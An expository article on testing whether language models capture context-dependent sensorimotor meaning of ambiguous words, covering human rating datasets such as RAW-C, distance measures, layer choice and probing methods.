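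The simplest mistake is to mark a model wrong for rating a different sense of the word. Suppose a model is given "jam" without a sentence and rates it low for taste, which would be correct for a traffic jam. Its rating will be several points below the human average. The tester might conclude that the model has not learned how jam tastes, even though it would have rated the food accurately.

A static embedding model has a single list of numbers for "market", which reflects every use of the word in the training text. If much of that text is financial news, the financial sense will weigh heavily in the numbers. The average human rating depends on which senses come to mind, and that doesn't have to match how often each sense appears in the training text. The embedding and the ratings may differ only because they combine the senses in different proportions.

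They may also agree, and then the test can overstate what the model knows. A test on isolated words includes only one rating for "market", so a static model's inability to tell a fish market from a stock market can't lower its score. Suppose people rate the smell of the four markets in context at 4, 1, 0 and 0. The static model has to give all four the same rating, and its best compromise is the average, 1.25. That is nearly three points too low for the fish market, an error that shows up only when the model is tested against ratings in context.

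This is why Trott and Bergen wanted models tested on changes between contexts as well as on isolated words. Bruera, Zamani and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy through the lens of psycholinguistic variables*, similarly object that language technology datasets often treat each sense as a separate dictionary entry. They prefer to treat meaning as varying gradually. Their raters judged the concreteness and sensory strength of words in short phrases, such as "open the newspaper", where the newspaper is an object, and "manage the newspaper", where it is an organisation. The researchers then tested whether static and contextual models could predict those ratings and distinguish the senses.

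### Reasons to keep isolated ratings

Ratings of isolated words are still useful. English has a large but finite vocabulary, so researchers can rate most of it, as the Lancaster norms show, whereas "market" alone could appear in a practically infinite number of sentences. Isolated ratings are also easy to reuse. A psychologist planning an experiment on "table" can look up its Lancaster ratings, but the ratings for "It was a wooden table" may be of little help with a sentence about a kitchen table.

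For some questions, researchers want to know the meaning that first comes to mind. That meaning can matter even when the context supports another one. Psychologists have found that readers often activate a homonym's dominant meaning anyway, which they call the subordinate-bias effect. Mixing meanings also does little harm to the concreteness ratings of many words, such as "organ", whose meanings are about equally concrete.

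One could also try to fill the gaps in a word's isolated ratings with the ratings of neighbouring words, for example by using "fish" to supply the smell that "market" alone lacks. Trott and Bergen tested a simple version of this idea. For pairs such as "furry bat" and "wooden bat", they calculated how far apart the Lancaster ratings of "furry" and "wooden" were, and used that distance to predict how closely related people judged the two uses of "bat" to be. Across 576 pairs, adding ratings of the ambiguous word in context improved the predictions substantially, so the neighbouring words' ratings didn't supply all the missing information when combined this simply. A more sophisticated method might do better, but the sentences were already short and almost identical apart from the word that changed.

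### Predicting brain activity

If readers automatically call up everything they associate with a word, ratings of isolated words should predict their brain responses fairly well, even when the words appear in sentences. Vinaya and Coulson (2026), in *Neural Evidence for Context-Dependent Sensorimotor Semantics*, tested this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Thirty-three adults read 164 of Trott and Bergen's sentences one word at a time. Each of 82 final words appeared in two contexts, such as "He liked the fish market" and "He liked the stock market".

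Vinaya and Coulson divided the period from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the final word into six windows and tried to predict the brain response in each. One statistical model used only the word's frequency. A second added the Lancaster ratings, and a third added the ratings in context instead. Each kind of rating was reduced to two numbers, the word's highest rating for any perceptual sense and its highest for any part of the body. They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalises extra predictors and is lower for better models. They treated a difference of 10 or more as robust.

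In the first window, neither kind of rating improved on word frequency. In every window from 300 milliseconds onwards, the ratings in context predicted best, with a margin of more than 60 over the Lancaster ratings. Stronger sensory ratings went with a more negative voltage towards the front and centre of the scalp, most clearly at 300 to 400 milliseconds, much as researchers have found for concreteness. Stronger action ratings went with a more positive voltage further back, most clearly at 700 to 800 milliseconds.

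Vinaya and Coulson conclude that context selects which sensorimotor information readers use, and that their findings challenge theories in which a word activates all of it automatically. The result is strong evidence that isolated ratings are the wrong choice for predicting responses to words in sentences, but weaker evidence about why. The Lancaster ratings are identical for "market" in both sentences, so they can't predict any difference between the two responses, whatever causes it. The statistical models controlled for word frequency but not for how predictable the final word was, which also affects EEG responses and may differ between "fish market" and "stock market". Such differences could account for some of the advantage of the ratings in context.

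## Collecting ratings of words in sentences

To find out how a sentence changes a word's sensory associations, researchers need sentences in which little else changes. The sentences in the Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms come from an older collection, which Trott and Bergen introduced in *RAW-C* (2021). *RAW-C* stands for "relatedness of ambiguous words, in context".

Trott and Bergen took 115 ambiguous words from earlier psychology experiments and wrote four sentences for each word, two for each meaning. The sentences for "bat" are "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". In most cases only one word changes, and the ambiguous word always keeps the same part of speech and the same ending. If people rate "bat" as more related to the hands in "He saw a wooden bat" than in "He saw a furry bat", sentence length and grammar can't explain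 the difference.

This control leaves the sentences sparse and a little odd. Trott and Bergen acknowledge that hand-written sentences don't reflect the full range of contexts in which people meet these words. Borrowing words from experiments may also skew the set, because experimenters pick words that suit their research questions. The set could overrepresent metaphor and metonymy (using the name of one thing for something connected with it).

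The changing word comes before the ambiguous word for the 84 nouns ("marinated lamb") but after it for the 28 verbs ("broke the promise"). The order makes no difference to people, who can read the whole sentence before they answer. But many language models process text only from left to right, so their embedding of "broke" can't reflect "promise". *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) tested models of this kind, so it could use only the nouns.

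### Deciding where one sense ends

Trott and Bergen labeled the meanings by looking up each word in two dictionaries, Merriam-Webster and the Oxford English Dictionary. Researchers often ask instead whether two meanings share a historical origin or seem related today, but those tests can conflict because meanings with a shared origin sometimes no longer seem related. Anyone can check a dictionary entry, and the labels don't depend on the ratings they later help explain.

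The two dictionaries disagreed only about "drill", which Trott and Bergen classed as a homonym, following the Oxford dictionary. For three other words, neither dictionary separated the two meanings. A "thick novel" is a physical object and a "best-selling novel" is a cultural one, for example, but both dictionaries treat them as the same sense. Trott and Bergen dropped these three words, which left 38 homonyms and 74 polysemous words. The weakness of the method is that dictionaries can miss distinctions most people would probably recognize, as they did with "novel".

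Each of the 112 words appears in four sentences, which make six pairs, so there are 672 pairs in total. The word has the same sense in two of its six pairs and different senses in the other four. Seventy-seven students rated how related the two uses were, from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning). Each student saw only one pair for each word, so each pair received about 13 ratings. Same-sense pairs averaged 3.46 and different-sense pairs 1.31. The leave-one-out correlation was 0.79.

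People's judgments mostly follow the dictionaries. Using only a pair's average relatedness, a simple statistical classifier correctly predicted whether the dictionaries listed one sense or two in 87% of cases, compared with 67% for always guessing "two". The line between homonymy and polysemy is less clear. Among different-sense pairs, the classifier put 79% in the right category, compared with 66% for always guessing polysemy. Polysemous words vary in how related their senses are. The senses of "chicken" in "pet chicken" and "roast chicken" are closely related, but the senses of "act" in "desperate act" and "magic act" are not. A test that used only the dictionary labels would treat these two cases alike.

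### Adding the sensorimotor ratings

Relatedness ratings record how far apart two uses of a word seem, but not how they differ. For the Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms, Trott and Bergen therefore asked the Lancaster questions about the ambiguous word in each of the 448 sentences. The word appeared in bold, with the rating scales underneath. They recruited 377 students, who received course credit. They removed 20 whose agreement with the other raters was more than two standard deviations below average, and another 74 who were not native speakers of English or had failed questions designed to catch bots. That left 283 raters. Offering course credit costs little, but it limited the sample to young students, and 223 of the 283 identified as female.

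Each student rated either the six senses or the five parts of the body, which roughly halved the work for each sentence. But because two separate groups supplied the 11 ratings, nobody can check, for example, whether the people who associate "fish market" with taste also associate it with the mouth.

Each student rated about 60 sentences and never saw the same word twice. Otherwise, someone who had just rated a fish market might exaggerate how much a stock market differs from it. But this rule also means that the ratings for two uses of a word always come from different people. If the people who saw "fish market" happened to give higher ratings in general, a tester can't correct for that by subtracting each person's rating of one use from their rating of the other.

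Trott and Bergen wanted at least ten ratings of each kind for every sentence. They first assigned sentences at random to 264 students, which by chance left some sentences with fewer than ten. They then gave 39 more students a mixture of sentences that needed ratings and sentences that already had enough. They used the sentences that already had enough to compare the new students' ratings with the existing averages, and agreement was about the same in both stages.

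This comes to roughly 93,000 individual ratings for only 112 words. Collecting just ten ratings on each scale for four sentences per word, for all 40,000 words in the Lancaster norms, would take 17.6 million ratings. At the speed and wage that Trott assumed for isolated words, that would cost at least $175,000, and many uses of common words would still have no ratings.

### Measuring the distance between two uses

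Each sentence now has a list of 11 average ratings. To compare two uses of a word, Trott and Bergen calculate the sensorimotor distance between their lists. This is the cosine distance mentioned earlier, or one minus the cosine of the angle between the lists:

distance = 1 − Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the ratings of the two uses on scale *i*. Since no rating is negative, the distance lies between 0 and 1. Researchers usually use the same formula to measure the distance between two uses in a model's embeddings (the distributional distance), so the two distances are at least the same kind of measure.

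Suppose there were only three scales, for sight, touch and smell, and that one use of a word was rated (4, 2, 2) and another (2, 4, 2). Multiplying the ratings scale by scale and adding the results gives 8 + 8 + 4 = 20. The squared ratings in each list add up to 24, so the bottom of the fraction is √24 × √24 = 24. The distance is 1 − 20/24, or about 0.17.

For (4, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 1), the products add up to 12, and the square roots, √24 and √6, also multiply to 12. So the distance is 0, although the second use is only half as sensory as the first.

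This could easily happen with real words, judging by the low ratings for financial markets. Metaphors may follow the same pattern. Trott and Bergen suggest that future research could test whether metaphorical senses, such as draining an account, are systematically weaker than the literal senses they come from, such as draining a pool. Cosine distance would be the wrong measure for that test because it ignores this kind of weakening.

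Other measures do register it:

| Measure | (4, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 1) | (4, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0 | 0.17 |
| Euclidean (straight-line) distance | 2.45 | 2.83 |
| Largest difference on one scale | 2 | 2 |
| Difference in highest rating | 2 | 0 |
| Difference in cube-root strength | 2.15 | 0 |

The last two rows compare overall strength, using the two measures that Trott and Bergen used to study sense dominance. These measures detect the weakening but not the switch from sight to touch. Euclidean distance and the largest single difference detect both kinds of change but don't distinguish between them. It is probably best to report cosine distance with a difference in strength.

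Cosine distance has the opposite problem when ratings are very low. Dividing (4, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 2) by 20 gives (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.1). The distance is still 0.17, even though no rating differs by more than 0.1 between the two uses. For abstract uses such as "criminal case", a few stray ratings could therefore produce a fairly large distance.

### How far apart the senses are

When two uses of a homonym have different senses, their ratings differ by an average of 1.79 points on the scale where they differ most, compared with 1.37 points for polysemous words. When the two uses share a sense, the average is almost the same for both kinds of word, at 0.94 for homonyms and 0.92 for polysemous words.

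Averaged over all 11 scales, the gaps are much smaller, at 0.64 points between the senses of homonyms, 0.54 between those of polysemous words and about 0.45 within a sense. So a change of sense seems to affect a few scales strongly and most of the others only slightly. For example, "jam" presumably gets a much lower taste rating when it refers to traffic than when it refers to food, while neither sense has much to do with the torso.

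Chance could account for a large part of the within-sense gap of 0.93, though it is hard to say how much. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and 18 people rate each sentence, the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/18), or 0.33, even when both sentences bring exactly the same experience to mind. The largest of 11 independent differences with that standard deviation would average about 0.64. The contrast between 0.93 and 1.79 is much better evidence than either number alone, because noise affects both. Trott and Bergen have released the individual responses, so a tester can measure the noise instead of assuming it.

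Sensorimotor distance gives the same order. It averaged 0.13 (SD 0.08) between the senses of homonyms, 0.08 (SD 0.07) between those of polysemous words, and a little over 0.04 within a sense. With this much spread, many polysemous pairs must be further apart than many homonymous ones, so the dictionary label is only a rough guide to the distance between senses, and a poor one for any particular word. Trott and Bergen still recommend giving priority to homonyms when collecting more ratings in context, since a single rating misrepresents them most.

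Pairs with a larger sensorimotor distance also got lower relatedness ratings, with a correlation of −0.53. In another experiment, people read a sentence about, for example, a roasted lamb or a friendly lamb, and then judged whether "She liked the marinated lamb" made sense. They were slower and less accurate when the sensorimotor distance between the two uses of a word was larger.

In that experiment, though, the dictionary boundary still helped to predict speed and accuracy after Trott and Bergen controlled for both sensorimotor distance and distributional distance. They interpret this as support for the view that people's word meanings have categories as well as gradual differences. The evidence is suggestive, but the boundary could also help only because it correlates with some gradual difference that neither distance measures. For example, the 11 scales omit social experience, which Trott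 and Bergen consider part of grounding.

### Other ways to supply a context

Raters can tell which meaning to rate without a whole sentence. In the Glasgow Norms, Scott and colleagues put a cue in brackets after each ambiguous word, as in "ball (sphere)" and "ball (dance)". The norms cover 871 cued meanings of 379 ambiguous words, usually two per word and at most five. No list contained more than one version of a word, and raters from the same community rated the lists with the uncued words. This makes comparing "ball" alone with "ball (dance)" cleaner than comparing ratings from Trott and Bergen's students with those from the Lancaster raters.

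A cue is easy to add and gives a rating for the sense in general, not for one sentence. But with one cue per sense, the ratings can't show how a sense varies from one use to another. Some raters may also have rated the cue itself, since it is hard to think about "ball (dance)" without thinking about dancing. Cues also pose a problem for testing models, because a word followed by a bracketed hint is unusual text.

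Bruera, Zamani and Poesio used verb–noun phrases such as "open the newspaper". These are more natural than bracketed cues, and the verb can bring out one aspect of the noun without anyone having to define a sense. If meaning varies gradually, as these researchers believe, "thick novel" and "best-selling novel" are good test items even though dictionaries don't distinguish these uses of "novel".

In *Literally Concrete or Figuratively Abstract?*, Knupleš, Frassinelli and colleagues also used verbs with their objects, and collected concreteness ratings for 5,814 phrases in English, German and Slovene. Their raters judged each phrase as a whole, so the ratings are less informative about either word. The noun affected the ratings more than the verb did. Phrases with a concrete verb and an abstract noun, such as "carry implication", had a median rating of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, while phrases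 with an abstract verb and a concrete noun had a median of 3.2.

Knupleš and colleagues also tried a different kind of question. Instead of rating phrases one at a time, people saw four and picked the most concrete and the most abstract, a method called best–worst scaling. A phrase's score depends on how often people picked it as each:

score = 3 + 2 · (times most concrete − times most abstract) / times shown

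To check reliability, the researchers split the responses in half at random and correlated the scores from the two halves. For the English phrases, the correlation was 0.89 with best–worst scaling and only 0.49 with ordinary ratings. Most of this gap comes from the number of judgments, since each phrase had about 40 best–worst judgments but only about nine ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 40 ratings per phrase would raise 0.49 to about 0.81. The rest of the gap may exist because best–worst scaling is more reliable or because the two groups of raters came from different websites.

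Best–worst scaling would not suit every sensorimotor scale. If none of four uses involves smell, choosing the one that involves it least is meaningless. The scores also depend on the other uses in the set, so a tester can't compare them directly with ratings from 0 to 5 such as the Lancaster norms.

Gehring and Roth (2025), in *AmbiStory*, gave people whole stories instead of single sentences. In one story, a couple who grew exotic fruit were running out of it, so they "went out for a date". One ending took them to a restaurant and the other to a large supermarket. Raters saw a definition of one meaning of "date" and judged from 1 to 5 how plausible that meaning was in the story.

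Paid online workers wrote the ambiguous sentences. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, added three sentences before each one, and two other workers each wrote an ending meant to favour one of the meanings. Gehring and Roth also kept a version of every story with no ending. They had 1,899 stories, or 3,798 combinations of a story and a meaning, with at least five ratings for each. Adding an ending changed the average rating of a meaning by 0.80 points, and swapping one ending for the other changed it by 1.18. The researchers deliberately kept some endings that hardly changed the ratings, because part of the test is judging how clearly an ending shows which meaning is intended.

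Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.506 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). If we treat that as the correlation between two raters, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.84. Raters disagreed most about the ambiguous stories and about rare meanings. For a story without an ending about "lousy" hotel blankets, they all rated the meaning "very bad" a 5, but rated "infested with lice" only a 2 or a 3.

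AmbiStory's ratings test something different from sensorimotor norms. A model might correctly identify that "date" means the fruit but still misjudge how strongly people associate dates with taste. Trott and Bergen's sentences leave little doubt about the intended meaning, so a wrong rating is more likely to reflect what the model has learned about that meaning. AmbiStory leaves the meaning in doubt and collects no sensorimotor ratings. Another drawback is that GPT-4o wrote part of every story, which could conceivably help models that write in a similar style.

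### Choosing a design

Matched sentences are best for testing whether a model registers the effect of a single word. If it treats "fish market" and "stock market" alike, the tester knows which word it failed to use. Natural sentences better show how a model handles the text people write, but they differ in so many ways that the cause of an error is hard to find. An earlier study with natural sentences found that BERT could distinguish homonymy from polysemy. Trott and Bergen found that it barely could, and they suggest this may be because their sentences were tightly controlled.

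Sense labels can test whether a model recognises a change of meaning, but they are too crude to be the only target. The Word in Context dataset has over 7,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled for whether a word has the same sense in both. These labels can't show whether a model treats a running cheetah as more like a running jaguar than a running toddler, because both pairs would be labelled as the same sense, but graded ratings can. Collecting both, as RAW-C does, takes little more work than collecting ratings alone, and a tester who distrusts the dictionaries behind the labels can ignore them.

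Sense labels also reduce the number of sentences that people have to rate. Trott and Bergen suggest adding sensorimotor ratings to existing collections that mark the sense of each word. Researchers could then apply the average rating for the furniture sense of "table" to new sentences that use the word in that sense. The average would not reflect the difference between polishing a table and lifting one, but it would exclude ratings of data tables.

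The hardest choice is how many raters to use per sentence, because with a fixed total number of ratings, using more raters makes each average more precise but leaves fewer sentences rated. Students gave each of the 448 sentences in the Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms about 18 ratings on each scale. With five ratings per sentence, they could have covered nearly 1,600 sentences. If two raters correlate at about 0.46, as Trott and Bergen's agreement figures imply, the reliability of the averages would fall from 0.94 to 0.81. That loss may seem acceptable for more than three times as many sentences.

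It is a worse exchange for anyone interested in how ratings change between sentences. When two uses of a word have similar ratings, subtracting one from the other removes much of what they have in common and leaves the noise of both. If *R* is the reliability of each average and *t* is the correlation that the two uses would have without any noise, the reliability of the difference between them is

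R_diff = R(1 − t) / (1 − R·t).

With *t* at 0.75, for example, 18 raters give a reliability of 0.80 for the difference, while five give only 0.52. A tester who wants to know whether a model captures the change in meaning from "fish market" to "stock market" should probably pay for more raters. For a question about averages over a whole class of words, it may be better to spend the money on more words, since all the Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms' findings about homonyms come from 38 of them.

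## Testing a model through its internal representations

Once people have rated "market" in several sentences, a tester can compare those ratings with the model's embeddings of the word. The tester can measure how much the embedding changes from one sentence to another, or train a probe that turns the embedding into a rating. Both methods require access to the numbers inside the model, which outsiders can get for open-weight models but not for closed models such as GPT-4.

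### Choosing which embedding to use

A language model such as BERT has more than one embedding for each word in a sentence. It starts with a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the other words, then passes the list through layers that each adjust the numbers based on the rest of the sentence. The large version of BERT has 24 layers, so a tester who includes the starting list can choose from 25 embeddings of "market" in a single sentence. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, has 65.

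This choice can reverse a result. In *A Continuous Approach to Metaphorically Motivated Regular Polysemy in Language Models*, Temerko, Garcia and Gamallo (2025) used 190 English sentences, many containing invented metaphors such as "the knee of the chair". They compared the embedding of the key word with the average embedding of its sentence, expecting the two to be more similar when people found the sentence acceptable. The strongest correlation between similarity and acceptability was 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B, in the fourth of its 32 layers, and −0.58 for the smaller version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, in the ninth of 12. The best layer and the best way of comparing embeddings varied between models with no clear pattern. Anyone who tries every layer and keeps the best one is likely to find some correlation, so it is safer to choose the layer with one set of words and calculate the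 score with another.

Temerko and colleagues got steadier results from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a word in its context. In English, surprisal correlated negatively with acceptability for every model, as strongly as −0.78. But surprisal only measures how unexpected a word is, so it can't show whether a model associates fish markets with smell.

Models also split text into tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. A less common word might become two or three tokens, each with its own embedding. *Start Making Sense(s)* and Tikhomirova and Wulff's study of psychNorms features both use the usual solution, which is to average these embeddings. Averaging is a little awkward for models that process text from left to right, because they calculate the first token's embedding before they receive the rest of the word. The problem is smaller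 when a tester compares uses of the same word. In Trott and Bergen's sentences, the ambiguous word always has the same form, so a model will normally split it the same way each time.

Left-to-right models have more trouble with Trott and Bergen's 28 verbs, because the clue to the verb's meaning comes after it. If two sentences are identical up to and including "broke", the model's embedding of "broke" is the same in both. The distributional distance is then 0, which looks like a failure to distinguish the senses, although the model may distinguish them by the end of the sentence. The verbs account for 168 of the 672 pairs, enough to lower a model's score considerably.

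Dropping the verbs is the simplest remedy and leaves 504 pairs. A tester could also put the clue first, as *Start Making Sense(s)* did in a separate analysis with sentences such as "The promise was broken". Nobody has rated the new wording, though, so the tester would have to assume the old ratings still apply. The tester could instead use a bidirectional model such as BERT, whose embedding of each word can reflect the words on both sides.

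### Measuring how far a word moves

Take "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". The tester runs each sentence through the model, takes the embedding of "lamb" from the same layer both times and calculates the cosine distance between the two embeddings. After repeating this for every pair of sentences, the tester fits a regression that predicts people's relatedness ratings from the distances:

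relatedness = b₀ + b₁ · distance + error.

If the model separates the uses of a word roughly as people do, b₁ is negative and the errors are small. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the human ratings that the regression explains.

In 2021, Trott and Bergen tried this with BERT and an older contextual model called ELMo. The distances correlated with people's ratings but varied too little. People rated two uses of the same sense as more similar than the distances implied, and unrelated senses of a homonym as less similar.

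Larger models have since done better. *Start Making Sense(s)* tested Pythia, a family of open-weight left-to-right models trained on the same text. On the noun pairs, the smallest model, with 14 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), had an R² of 0.15 at its best layer. A model with 410 million parameters reached 0.524. The best result was 0.598, from a model with 6.9 billion, so most of the improvement had occurred by 410 million parameters.

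The study compares these results with a human level of 0.64, close to the square of the leave-one-out correlation of 0.79 for these ratings. A model can exceed a leave-one-out correlation, though, and with about 13 raters per pair, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the human ceiling at an R² of about 0.96. So cosine distance leaves much of the variation in people's judgments unexplained, even in the best of these models.

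### Adding the human sensorimotor ratings

Some of what distributional distance doesn't capture might be sensory, so Trott and Bergen compared it with sensorimotor distance. Sensorimotor distance alone explains about 28% of the variation in relatedness (the square of its correlation of −0.53).

They used 12 bidirectional models from the BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT families, so that they could include the verbs. These families date from 2018 and 2019, and the results may not apply to current models. For each model, they tried to predict whether two uses crossed a sense boundary, and how related people found them. In each case they fitted one regression with distributional distance, one with sensorimotor distance and one with both, and compared them with the AIC, the measure of fit that Vinaya and Coulson also used:

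AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here *k* is the number of values the regression estimates from the data, and *L* is its likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted regression. A better fit lowers the AIC, while each extra predictor raises it by 2. Trott and Bergen treated a difference of more than 4 as support for the regression with the lower AIC. They did the same for people's accuracy and response times in the experiment on whether sentences made sense.

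| What the regressions predict | Models whose distributional distance beat sensorimotor distance | Models for which using both beat distributional distance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sense boundary | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Relatedness | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Accuracy | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Response time | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The models did well given that sensorimotor distance had an advantage, since it is based on ratings from people who read the same sentences. Two of the three models that did worse than sensorimotor distance on sense boundaries were multilingual. Trott and Bergen suggest that models that represent many languages may have less capacity for separating the senses of English words.

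The most striking result is that people's ratings improved the predictions of sense boundaries and relatedness for every model. But the improvements need not have been large. For an ordinary regression with *n* items, adding one predictor lowers the AIC by

n · ln(RSS₁ / RSS₂) − 2,

where RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums of squared errors before and after. With 672 pairs, this exceeds 4 once the extra predictor removes about 0.9% of the remaining squared error. If distributional distance left 60% of the variation in relatedness unexplained, for example, sensorimotor distance would only have to bring that down to 59.5%. The six pairs for each word also share four sentences, so an ordinary regression, which treats them as independent, would make a small improvement look more certain than it is.

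For comparison, adding sensorimotor distance to the baseline built from neighbouring words' ratings in isolation improved the fit by the equivalent of about 140 AIC points. But that baseline doesn't use a language model, so this improvement isn't evidence about what BERT has learned.

Trott and Bergen report only the best layer of each model, which they chose using the same data. A model with 24 layers therefore had 24 chances to outperform sensorimotor distance, which had only one. This probably somewhat inflates the 9 of 12 and 7 of 12 results. Choosing the best layer can't easily explain why adding people's ratings helped in all 12 cases, because a well-chosen layer leaves less for the ratings to add, as long as both regressions used the same layer.

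Sensorimotor distance predicted people's accuracy and response times on its own, but it improved on predictions from distributional distance for only about half the models. Perhaps quick judgments depend more on how familiar a combination of words is, which a model trained to predict text should represent well. Or response times may be too noisy to show a small additional effect.

### What the distance can miss

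Trott and Bergen conclude that people's word meanings combine sensory information with information from language. Their results fit that view, but they don't show that the models' embeddings lack sensory information, because the regressions include only the distance between two embeddings, a single number that summarises hundreds of differences.

Suppose an embedding had three numbers and the last one recorded smell. "Market" might be (10, 5, 1) in "fish market" and (10, 5, 0) in "stock market". The cosine distance between them is only about 0.004 because the two large numbers dominate the calculation, but a probe that used only the last number would separate them. In real models, too, a few very large numbers often dominate similarity scores. Temerko and colleagues tried putting all the numbers on a common scale to prevent this, but no single adjustment worked best for every model.

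Similarity can be misleading for opposites. "Happy" and "sad" appear in many of the same contexts, so their embeddings tend to be close together even though their meanings conflict. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained a probe to sort pairs of words into synonyms, opposites, more general terms, more specific terms and unrelated words. With embeddings from the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, the probe correctly identified 98% of the opposites but only 74% of the synonyms. The embeddings contained information about opposites that a tester could have missed by looking only at how similar two words were.

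The distance between two senses can even shrink while their effects on the model's predictions grow. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed ambiguous words through three left-to-right models. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance between the two uses of a homonym rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers. Yet the next-word predictions differed most in the late layers. When the researchers substituted a word's late-layer embedding from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the ten most probable next words matched those for the first sentence.

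The substitution result is less impressive than it sounds. A model calculates its prediction of the next word from the final embedding of the current one, so replacing that embedding near the end of the process is almost certain to change the prediction. Some of the sentences also give the clue to a word's meaning only after the word itself. In "The bank of the river was muddy", a left-to-right model has received only "The" before "bank", so its embedding of "bank" can't reflect the river. Part of the distance between that embedding and the one for "bank" in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" must therefore come from the preceding words, not the riverbank sense. Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat a small cosine distance as proof that a model has confused two meanings.

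### Training a probe

A probe uses people's ratings to learn which parts of an embedding matter. For smell, a linear probe predicts

smell = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where the x's are the *d* numbers in the word's embedding and the w's are weights. The tester collects embeddings for several thousand rated words, sets some of the words aside and finds the weights that best predict the ratings of the others. The probe then predicts ratings for the words that the tester set aside, and only those predictions count towards the score.

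Testing on new words is essential because embeddings are so long. Qwen3-32B has 5,120 numbers per embedding. With 3,200 training words, an ordinary regression could normally find weights that reproduce every rating exactly, even if the ratings were random. Tikhomirova and Wulff, who trained their probes on about this many words at a time, used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

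Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + αΣwⱼ².

The first term is the squared error between the ratings yᵢ and the predictions ŷᵢ. The second penalizes large weights, and a larger α strengthens the penalty. The penalty makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training words.

Their study, from January 2026, is also one of the best sources on newer models. Five of its ten models are left-to-right models released in late 2024 or 2025 (Mistral-24B, Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B), and the other five are bidirectional.

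Tikhomirova and Wulff tried three ways of getting an embedding for a word. They gave the model the word alone, put it in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", or averaged its embeddings from 50 sentences found on the web. The question and the averaging both worked better than the word alone for every feature, although most of the human ratings came from people who saw the word alone. Averaging worked best, but the question did nearly as well with much less computation. The average still mixes a word's senses in the proportions in which they occur on the web, so it has the same weakness as a static embedding.

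Tikhomirova and Wulff also trained their probes on shuffled ratings to check that the probes had found something specific to each feature. They calculated selectivity by subtracting the R² for the shuffled ratings from the R² for the real ones. The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any feature in any model. Information about word frequency was easiest to recover from relatively early layers, and information about emotion and concreteness from later ones. When words appeared in context, much of each network stayed within 80–90% of its peak, so the exact layer may not matter much as long as it isn't close to the end.

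However, selectivity can favor a layer that predicts the real ratings less well. A probe trained on shuffled ratings usually does worse than guessing the average, which gives a negative R², and subtracting a negative number raises the score. A layer with an R² of 0.50 for the real ratings and −0.10 for the shuffled ones scores 0.60, while a layer with 0.52 and −0.02 scores only 0.54. This affects the results for the bidirectional models, where the last fifth of the layers contained the best one in 7% of cases by selectivity but 30% by ordinary R². For the left-to-right models, the figure was below 1% by either measure, so the advice to avoid late layers is much firmer for them.

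### Predicting the Lancaster ratings

Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, trained a probe called SENSE to predict all 11 scales of the Lancaster norms. They matched 34,110 of the items with embeddings from BERT and two static models, word2vec and GloVe. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and set aside 15% of the items for the final test. Always guessing the average for each scale gave a mean squared error of 0.028. A small neural network reduced this to between 0.016 and 0.017, depending on the embeddings.

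On the original scale of 0 to 5, the typical error fell from about 0.84 points to 0.63. The embeddings evidently contain a good deal of sensorimotor information, although the models learned only from text. But an error of 0.63 is roughly as large as the average difference that Trott and Bergen found between ratings of words in isolation and in context, so the probe could easily miss a sentence's effect on a word's rating.

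The errors were smallest for taste and smell, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that text captures these senses well. Small errors alone don't show this, because most words are rated near 0 for taste and smell, so a probe can get close to most ratings just by predicting values near 0. The probe also beat the baseline on these scales, which is better evidence, but it might have done so just by recognising words for food.

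The random division of the words may also have made the test too easy. "Bus stop" could be in the test data while "bus" was in the training data, and for the static models the embedding of "bus stop" is the average of those for "bus" and "stop". With word2vec, the lowest error of all (0.015) came from predicting each word's ratings from those of the five training words with the closest embeddings. As a precaution, Diera and Scherp kept all forms of a word on the same side of the division. For sensorimotor ratings, an even stricter test would hold out a whole category, such as fish, and check whether the probe can order its members by smell.

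Gupta and colleagues ran nonsense words such as "crilollering" through BERT and the probe, and asked 281 students which ones they associated with each sense or part of the body. The predictions correlated significantly with the students' choices on six of the 11 scales, including internal sensations (0.73) and hearing (0.69), but not on those for smell or touch. These results are better evidence about sound and spelling than about word meaning, because a nonsense word has no established meaning to recover. The probe must have been responding to the words' spelling, and it may partly do so with real words too.

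### New words and new contexts

These probes predict one rating per word, so they can't show whether the embedding of "market" changes correctly between "fish market" and "stock market". Testing this requires ratings of words in context and a different way of dividing the data.

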